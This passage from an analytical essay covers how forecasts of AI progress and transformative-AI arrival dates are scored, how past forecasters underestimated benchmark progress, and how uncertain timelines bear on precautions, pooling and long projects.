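A finer check records where each outcome fell in the forecaster's stated percentiles. If a forecaster's 70th percentile for a test score was 50%, and AI then scored 50%, the outcome fell at the 70th percentile. Over many questions, a tenth of a calibrated forecaster's outcomes fall in each tenth of the distribution. The distributions are too narrow if outcomes cluster at both ends, and off-centre if they cluster at one end.

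Neither check rewards precision. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does, and it also penalizes bad calibration:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − S(x)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is x or less. S(x) is 0 for values below the actual outcome and 1 from there on. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is for a date in whole years, the integral becomes a sum with one term per year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of year 1, then 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% by the ends of the next four years, and the event happens in year 2. The score is

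0.1² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.6 − 1)² + (0.9 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.67

The table compares this forecast with a more confident one and a vaguer one:

| Forecast | Chance by end of years 1 to 5 | Score if it happens in year 2 | Score if it happens in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of year 3 | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Centred on year 3 | 10, 30, 60, 90, 100% | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| All five years equally likely | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

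For someone who is certain of one year, the score is the number of years by which they are wrong. The vague forecast scores better only when the outcome is a surprise. The score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. The equivalent for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

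### Why arrival dates cannot be scored yet

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can fully score forecasts of when it will. Each year without it adds a squared error to a forecaster's total, but these errors have been tiny so far. If it does not arrive by the end of 2026, a forecaster who gave a 10% chance that it would adds 0.01 for that year, and one who gave 1% adds 0.0001. These errors don't measure the accuracy of anyone's probabilities for the 2040s.

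The lesser milestones that AI has already reached are a biased sample for scoring forecasts. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. When Lehmann checked the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, counting only events with known outcomes, the perfect forecaster seemed to have set every probability too low. This is because events that happen early are counted at once, while those that have not happened yet are left out until they happen or their deadlines pass.

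The effect also appears in real data. Of 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, only 35 had deadlines that had not yet passed, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 questions raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

Lehmann recommends leaving such questions out until their deadlines, or collecting a probability for each year so that forecasts can be scored up to any date. If a forecaster had given each of twenty AI milestones a 5% chance of happening by 2025, then on average one should have happened by then. An article about that one alone would make the forecaster look foolish, even though the twenty forecasts taken together would show nothing wrong.

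Many informal checks of AI forecasts are made before the forecast period ends, when a prediction that AI won't do something by December 31 may already have failed but can't yet have come true. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the year. About a month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative. By August, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an 80% prediction that AI would not play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old had failed.

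Forecasters who care about their reputations may also adjust their probabilities in anticipation of being scored. Lehmann notes that forecasters can score well soon by putting a high probability on early dates, but must wait years for any credit for putting it on late dates, so impatient forecasters have a reason to overstate the probability of early arrival.

The best available substitutes are questions with fixed, fairly near deadlines, such as the top score on a benchmark or a company's revenue at the end of a given year. Researchers have also compared model inputs with later measurements, which revealed the error about algorithmic progress in the biological anchors model.

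### Benchmarks and a gold medal in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast, debated and revised their answers over four stages. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that persuaded others. The 172 questions covered periods from the next few years to 2100.

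By mid-2025, 38 of them had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
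| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance of a result at least that good, the experts' distributions don't look very bad. Three of the four outcomes fell inside their 80% range, and the gold medal fell just outside it. Only QuALITY fell inside the superforecasters' 80% range. In all four cases, progress was faster than the median forecast of either group.

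How strongly this counts against the forecasters depends on how independent the four outcomes were. If they were fully independent, the probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. If a single underlying cause determined all four, the probability of them all happening would be the lowest of the four probabilities, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, which would favour the experts by less than a factor of four. Largely the same advances in language models raised all four results, so the truth is presumably closer to the second calculation.

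The gold medal question is also part of Lehmann's biased sample. Forecasters in the tournament predicted the year in which AI would first win gold, so the question would still be open if the models had not won it in July 2025. The benchmark scores are less biased evidence.

These forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies, so the cause of their error was specific to AI rather than a general pessimism about technology. The two groups' median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least thirty times the actual amount.

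### A one-year survey with ranges

The best data on ranges come from a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people to forecast the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes. Most of the forecasters had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media. They were fairly junior and unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Participants could also add 80% ranges to their forecasts:

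| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
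| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the forecasters' 80% ranges contained the outcome. That is much better calibration than in the general-knowledge experiments, where 90% ranges often contain the answer only half the time. It probably helped that the forecasters had recent scores to extrapolate from and were predicting only a year ahead.

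The figure has some weaknesses. Fewer than two in five participants gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld outcome upwards from 66.3% after publication, so the 86% may be out of date. The total includes 906 ranges but only seven outcomes. If AI companies' revenue had grown threefold instead of almost fivefold, dozens of misses would have been hits.

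The forecasters did better on the five benchmarks, where average coverage was 81%, than on the two questions about the wider world, where it was 65%. For revenue, the survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data that was several months old, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also assumed too little growth. Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct starting figure, the two- to threefold growth they assumed would have led to at most $19.2 billion, which was still below actual revenue.

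The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question, though three questions are too few to show much about accuracy.

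### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger effort in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

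For most quantities, the panelists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. Half of all outcomes should fall outside the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves to form a linear pool. For the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while the pool's were 7% and 35%. Across all such questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the pool's variance, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%.

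Few outcomes are known so far for the panel's forecasts, but AI has already surpassed several of them. Some of the outcomes come from Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and panel member, who scored 18 months of predictions in October, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
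| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a coding test, in 2026 | 14% (experts) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

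The largest forecasting error was on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed that score four years early. Todd expected more progress than most panelists but still predicted a score of just 32% for the end of 2026, which is less than AI had reached by the end of 2025. The AI Digest's participants had much less standing as experts and made their forecasts at least half a year before Todd, but their median forecast for 2025 was nearly perfect.

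The coding result was less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that one model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, already far above the 14% forecast. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so the forecast amounts to two correct answers and the result to five. Other models had already solved three problems between them.

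Forecasts of time horizons are easier to compare with events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, in which panelists knew that AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Earlier that year, the AI Futures Project had estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, which would give about 6 hours by December. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

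By contrast, forecasters missed only slightly on AI-assisted work. The outcome for the end of 2025 was less than 2 percentage points above the typical forecast, within the pool's standard deviation of nearly 6 points.

Lehmann's warning applies to this table too. In the first four rows, AI passed or nearly passed the forecast before the deadline. If AI had been progressing more slowly than the panel expected, nobody could have confirmed it yet. The misses are still real, because the questions about test scores concern the highest result so far, which can't fall. But the table can't show what share of all the panel's forecasts will turn out too low.

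Some of the panel's answers may be hard to score. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gives a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025) points out that the survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone sure that 23% of panelists will choose it would answer 23, even if they thought there was no chance of rapid progress. Checking the answers in 2030 would therefore measure how well people predicted the panel's vote, not how well calibrated they were about AI.

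### Who missed, and by how much

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In his judgement, readers should have assumed that what the leaders predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* story was among the most accurate forecasts overall, but it underestimated revenue. It forecast annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

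AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In late 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The median expert on the panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040, and Todd had estimated 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

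Todd's own ranges did better than his medians. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as inside his range and two as much too slow. If he used the panel's usual 50% ranges, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would get. But two of the three successes had deadlines at the end of 2026, and one of these, his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, could still prove too high.

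### Too narrow, off-centre or both

A low coverage figure alone doesn't show whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow or centred in the wrong place. Suppose 80% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes. If the ranges are centred correctly, they are about two thirds as wide as they should be, and 20% of outcomes fall on each side. Ranges of the right width would give the same coverage if their centre were off by one standard deviation, but 39% of outcomes would then fall on one side and 1% on the other.

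The AI record looks more like the second case. All four tournament outcomes were higher than the forecasters expected, as were five of the seven in the AI Digest survey, although RE-Bench and FrontierMath were only slightly higher. The exceptions were the SWE-bench score and public concern about technology. The ranges in that survey were nearly the right width, and those of the tournament's experts were not far off. Superforecasters probably had both problems, since they gave only a 2.3% chance to something that happened within three years.

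The two faults call for different corrections. In the invented example, where the median wait is 10 years, they change the tails like this:

| Correction | Within 3 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 14% |
| Move the median to 7 years, same spread | 20% | 7% |
| Keep the median, widen the spread by about 40% | 19% | 22% |

Both corrections raise the early tail by about the same amount, but one halves the late tail and the other increases it by half. The record of AI forecasts is therefore a reasonably clear reason to raise early probabilities, but it does not clearly support either raising or lowering late ones.

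An off-centre forecast is a problem for pooling as well. Suppose each forecaster's error has a shared part, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and an individual part, with a standard deviation of 4. The typical error of an average of n forecasters is

√(2² + 4²/n)

The typical error of the average forecast is 4.5 years with one forecaster and 2.04 years with 100, and it never falls below 2 years however many forecasters are added. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so individual errors were large and pooling removed much of them. But if almost all the superforecasters thought a gold medal very unlikely, no method of averaging could have brought their probability near 50%.

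Todd's explanation of his own errors shows how sensible people can make the same error. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so everyone who did the same underestimated progress. A distribution with one peak for each trend would have shown that the outcome depended on which trend held. He also failed to appreciate that, early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

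Correcting every new forecast for past underestimation would be risky. Epoch AI found that the AI Digest participants' forecasts for FrontierMath were far too low before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and somewhat too high afterwards. Todd says he fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and became more accurate. If other forecasters have learned the same lesson, a further adjustment would overcorrect their forecasts. But the panel's answers about time horizons suggest that many forecasters had not learned it by the spring of 2026.

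### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

Over all 38 tournament questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

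The experts' advantage in forecasting AI may not last. On the new panel, experts and superforecasters mostly agree, and where they differed in 2025, experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026, however, superforecasters had earlier median dates than experts both for AI that can reliably complete eight-hour tasks (2028 compared with 2030) and for AGI (2047 compared with 2050).

Individual tournament participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Even the median of the forecasts was only weakly better than the no-change rule and no better than the trend rule. The rules did well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, but a forecast of no change would have done very badly on AI.

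Extending the trend would have worked better on AI, and some of the worst misses came from people who didn't do it. On Cybench, several participants in the AI Digest survey reasoned that the test seemed hard, or that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, instead of looking at how fast scores were rising. But forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend. The growth rates they commonly used for revenue were too low, and a line through AI progress before 2024 was too flat. A forecaster can at least calculate what the trends from the last year and the last five years give before departing from either.

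Forecasts on other subjects can be well calibrated. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved prediction-market contracts, in twelve domains and with horizons from hours to years, and found that events happened about as often as their market prices implied. That average can hide errors in individual domains, and EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that the same research found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Prediction markets also have the advantage of many questions about mostly unrelated events, while AI forecasters have a few dozen questions at best, and a single year of rapid progress in language models can decide most of them.

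### From benchmarks to arrival dates

Nearly all of this evidence concerns benchmarks, which are only loosely connected to transformative AI. The tests are also unstable. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and the final RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI says that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, so a high score doesn't show that AI can automate that research.

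Outside the benchmarks, forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Todd and most others correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster could therefore accept that AI's abilities have grown faster than expected and still defend a late date for transformative AI. A late date for the Automated Coder would be harder to defend on those grounds, because that milestone is much closer to what the benchmarks measure.

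We also can't tell from the record whose long-range forecasts to trust. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what follows from them. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected machines to surpass humans at every task after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

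The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.09.

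## Using and reporting the tails in decisions

Governments, funders and researchers have to plan before anyone knows which long-range forecasts are right. Most of these plans depend on the chance that transformative AI arrives before or after a particular date, which a median doesn't give. Someone preparing for an emergency needs the early tail, while someone starting a long project needs the chance that they will have time to finish it.

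### Thresholds and lead times

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if transformative AI arrives within three years, but is worthless if it arrives later. If p is the chance of arrival within three years, the precaution is worth buying when

p × $100 million > $10 million

The threshold is therefore 10%. In the invented example, the chance is 12% when both the gap G and the growth rate g are uncertain, and 8% when only the gap is. A forecaster who puts a range on growth buys the precaution, and one who treats growth as known turns it down. Both report a median of 10 years:

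| Uncertain inputs | Median | Arrival within 3 years | Precaution | Five-year project finishes in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 10 years | 1% | Reject | 90% |
| Gap only | 10 years | 8% | Reject | 79% |
| Both | 10 years | 12% | Buy | 75% |

A mistake this close to the threshold costs little. On average, the precaution is worth $2 million more than it costs at 12% and $2 million less at 8%, so finding out which figure is right is worth at most $2 million. If the precaution would prevent $1 billion of damage, the threshold would be 1%, and either figure would justify taking it.

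Preparation time can matter more. If the precaution takes two years to set up, it helps only if AI arrives in the third year. The chance of that is 6%, which is too low to justify the money. If a year passes without transformative AI and nothing else changes, the chance of arrival within the following three years rises from 12% to 17%, so someone who rejected the precaution at 8% should redo the calculation a year later.

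The natural alternative to the five-year project is five one-year projects in a row. On average, about 4.4 of these would finish before the milestone. The long project has a 75% chance of finishing, so to match them it has to be worth about 5.8 short ones. With no risk of running out of time, it would have to be worth 5. The risk of early arrival therefore raises the required value by about a sixth. This is less than a one-in-four chance of failure might suggest, because the later short projects face the same risk.

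### How pooling changes the decision

With several experts, the pooling rule can settle the decision. Take the two experts whose median waits were 3 and 30 years, and offer the same precaution to people who pool their forecasts differently:

| Pooling rule | Median | Arrival within 3 years | Precaution | Five-year project finishes in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 9.5 years | 25% | Buy | 61% |
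| Averaging log years | 9.5 years | 5% | Reject | 82% |
| Log-odds pool | 9.5 years | 2% | Reject | 88% |
| Averaging years | 16.5 years | 0.7% | Reject | 96% |

Only someone using the linear pool buys the precaution. The stakes are larger this time, because it has an average net gain of $15 million under the linear pool and an average net loss of about $8 million under the log-odds pool.

A decision-maker who can't choose the weights can work out how much weight the early expert would need to justify the precaution. The early expert gives a 50% chance of arrival within three years and the late expert gives practically none, so the precaution is worth taking if the early expert has more than a 20% chance of being right. This is still a linear pool, but people who would never agree on exact weights may agree on whether the early expert's weight should be above one fifth.

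### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in his essay "Broad Timelines" (Forethought, March 2026) that most people should have a wide distribution rather than short or long timelines. One reason is that very well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow range must think that their peers have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly, although among equals this happens half the time. The disagreement also draws on several fields, and no one person can judge all the evidence. Ord's other reason is that leading forecasters have wide distributions. He thinks a mix of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil would be a reasonable choice. Such a mix amounts to a linear pool with three members.

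The argument from disagreement is good for someone with no special knowledge, but weaker for a forecaster who has evidence the others haven't seen. It is also a better guide to how wide a distribution should be than to where its centre should lie, and AI forecasters have mostly gone wrong on the centre.

Ord's median forecast is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. His milestone is AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. When a reader of Forethought's essay objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that such milestones were vague and might be reached at different times, Ord agreed but kept his definition because he wants to forecast the deadline by which work on AI has to have had its effect. A precise milestone, such as AI that can replace people in 99% of remote jobs, would need a second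 forecast of how it relates to that deadline, and its date might depend on the hardest 1% of jobs. However, people may never agree on whether a forecast that uses Ord's definition was right.

His 10th percentile is three years, so he would be indifferent between taking the $10 million precaution and skipping it. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 20%, so he would give a five-year project about an 80% chance of finishing. His median wait is two years longer than in the invented example and his late tail is much longer, but neither difference would change these two decisions much.

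Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into presidential terms and finds that AI is most likely to arrive in the next term. A government that planned only for that term would still have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. It would be unprepared if AI arrived in the current term, and would miss what it could have done with the extra years if AI arrived after the next term.

He also warns officials against two ways of misusing uncertainty. One is picking whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is waiting for experts to agree, which they probably won't do until AI is already transforming the world and only crude, last-minute responses are left.

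Ord encourages long projects more than people usually do in discussions of AI. After finishing his book *The Precipice*, he thought there was no time to write another, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. He now thinks this was a mistake, because a one-in-five chance of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, accounting for AI's arrival will leave it the best option about half the time.

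*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises a July interview in which Ord allowed for a larger loss. He said a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. The arithmetic is right, but the multipliers are hard to know in advance. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, but organisations that failed would be less encouraging examples.

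Ord's median was still 2038 in July, before METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic. Someone who moves the median to five years away because of that report would give a five-year project an even chance of finishing in time. The project would then lose half its value, the larger loss Ord allowed for.

If AI arrives late, plans that fit today's politics may also be out of date. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, different companies may lead in AI, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore recommends a portfolio in which somebody prepares for each plausible arrival period, though individuals can specialise. People who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI might come first.

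### Whether most people should work on early arrival

Another reader of Forethought's essay accepted nearly all of this but still thought most people should concentrate on early arrival, because their work would matter more if AI came early. The reader argued that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, that early arrival is more dangerous, and that a world resembling the present one is easier to plan for and think about concretely. This reader expected work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, but thought work aimed at late arrival would be less useful if AI came early. The reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

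How far this should shift a portfolio depends on how much more good the early work does. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a period does the same amount of good if AI arrives in that period, and none otherwise. The best split then matches the probabilities, so with Kokotajlo's forecast, 28% of the budget goes to the current presidential term. If each doubling does twice as much good in the current term as in any other, its share rises to 44%. A tenfold advantage raises it to 80%. A funder can also raise more money for the later periods later on, which is a reason to spend more of today's budget on the current term.

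Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions whether early work has such an advantage. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The value of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in the probability of a takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without one. The note estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% better in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very fast progress could put power in a few hands. Lowering the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is therefore worth as much as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

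Resources also have more time to grow. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. But governments and others will probably be doing more by then, leaving fewer good opportunities. Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover does most good if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years. It considers researchers who can start immediately suited to the early end of that range, and funders to the late end. Work on making the future better in other ways probably does most good if AI takes more than 10 years.

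The estimates of how good each future would be are very speculative, but the distinction between researchers and funders doesn't depend much on them. An experienced researcher can start tomorrow, but it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year.

Much of this dispute is about probability. Assume that work aimed at arrival within five years is useless if arrival comes later, and that work aimed at later arrival is useless if it comes sooner. For someone who gives arrival within five years a 20% chance, as Ord does, the early work is the better choice only if it would count more than four times as much. For the reader who gave a 50% chance, any advantage is enough. The two could therefore agree completely about leverage and still give opposite advice. Their milestones do differ, though, and fully automated AI research could come some time before Ord's transformative AI.

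### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think governments should not base policy on numbers like these. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against relying on estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction, but some of the argument also applies to arrival dates.

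Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but there are no earlier cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory for the risk from AI. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, at least 100 times what the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters gave. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs better grounds than such judgements before it imposes costs on people who reasonably disagree.

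A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's very small probabilities can be trusted. If one forecaster knew the true probability of every event, and another gave the same forecasts but never went below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their logarithmic scores which was better, or a trillion with the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record. But they worry that a milestone defined precisely enough to score may mean little. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would match humans by 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined matching humans by performance on graduate exams.

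Arrival dates fall between these cases. Transformative AI has no precedent either, and Narayanan and Kapoor specifically criticise models that estimate its requirements from the brain's computation. A 12% chance is much easier to test than one in a million, but the test would still need about 600 independent events to which a forecaster had given 12%. That is how many it would take to tell whether such events happen 12% or 8% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way. AI forecasters have far fewer, so nobody can show from a track record that the probability is on the right side of a 10% threshold for taking the precaution.

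But people who refuse to give a probability still have to decide. Turning down the $10 million precaution makes sense only if the chance of arrival within three years is under 10%, even if the official never states a probability. A reader of AI as Normal Technology argued similarly that if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in either of their claims, that restricting AI development is unnecessary or that it would increase the risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

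Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions limit people's freedom and so need a stronger justification than leaving people alone. This is a reasonable view about who bears the burden of proof, but it doesn't avoid probabilities, because how much proof to require depends on the harm from acting too late. Ord replied to a reader of Forethought's essay that scientists normally stay silent until the evidence is strong, but policymakers facing such high stakes need the partial evidence that exists.

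Their longer essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, describes what they consider the median outcome without putting probabilities on it. They recommend that governments work to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to whatever happens. But a median implies only that faster and slower outcomes are about equally likely, so a reader deciding whether to take the precaution still needs to know how much faster the fastest tenth of outcomes would be.

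### Plans that work across many scenarios

Resilience belongs to a wider family of methods that look for plans instead of forecasts. The best known is robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. Analysts normally predict the future and then recommend the best response. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes doing this "backward". Analysts start with a plan, run a model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the plan's failures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again.

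Their main example is a Southern California water agency whose 25-year plan had ignored climate change. They tested the plan in 200 cases, and in 120 it failed, meaning that the total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. Three of the six uncertain inputs explained the failures, but only in combination: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. Failures fell to about 30 when the agency kept the same first steps but checked supply and demand every five years and corrected the plan if the gap grew too large. The agency chose a version of this approach with a few extra early investments, which failed in 25 cases.

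The same method works on the timeline example. Skipping the precaution is a mistake if the wait is under three years, that is, if the gap G is less than three times the annual growth rate g. An official who is sure the gap is at least 4 orders of magnitude and growth is at most 1.2 orders of magnitude a year can safely skip it, because the shortest possible wait is then 3.3 years. People can discuss whether those limits are right without agreeing on a distribution.

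Robust plans also tend to be mixtures. The table gives invented scores for three ways of spending a budget. The last column is the plan's largest regret, meaning how far it can fall short of the best plan for what actually happens:

| Plan | Arrival within 5 years | Later arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparations only | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Five-year project only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
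| Half the budget on each | 7 | 7 | 3 |

With the example's 25% chance of arrival within five years, the project alone has the best average score, 7.5. The mixed plan averages half a point less, but it avoids a very low score because it scores 7 whatever happens. It has the best average if the chance of arrival within five years is between 30% and about 63%. Someone using the linear pool of the two experts, which gives 39%, would therefore choose the mixed plan, while someone using any of the other three pooling rules would choose the project.

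Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared this kind of trade with other approaches in a simple model of a lake that suddenly deteriorates when pollution passes an unknown threshold. They found that robust plans may be better than optimal ones if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different plans to choose from. Both conditions seem to hold for AI policy, though a lake is a much simpler system.

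Robust decision making still requires judgements about likelihood, because someone has to decide which cases are plausible enough to test. The 120 failures out of 200 are not a 60% chance of failure, for the same reason that cells in a scenario table are not probabilities. The rule of choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret has a further problem, because it selects the mixed plan even if early arrival has a one-in-a-million chance. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord considers choosing a plan to minimise regret a common mistake. He mostly means choosing out of fear of feeling foolish after years of wasted work, but his criticism also applies to the mathematical rule.

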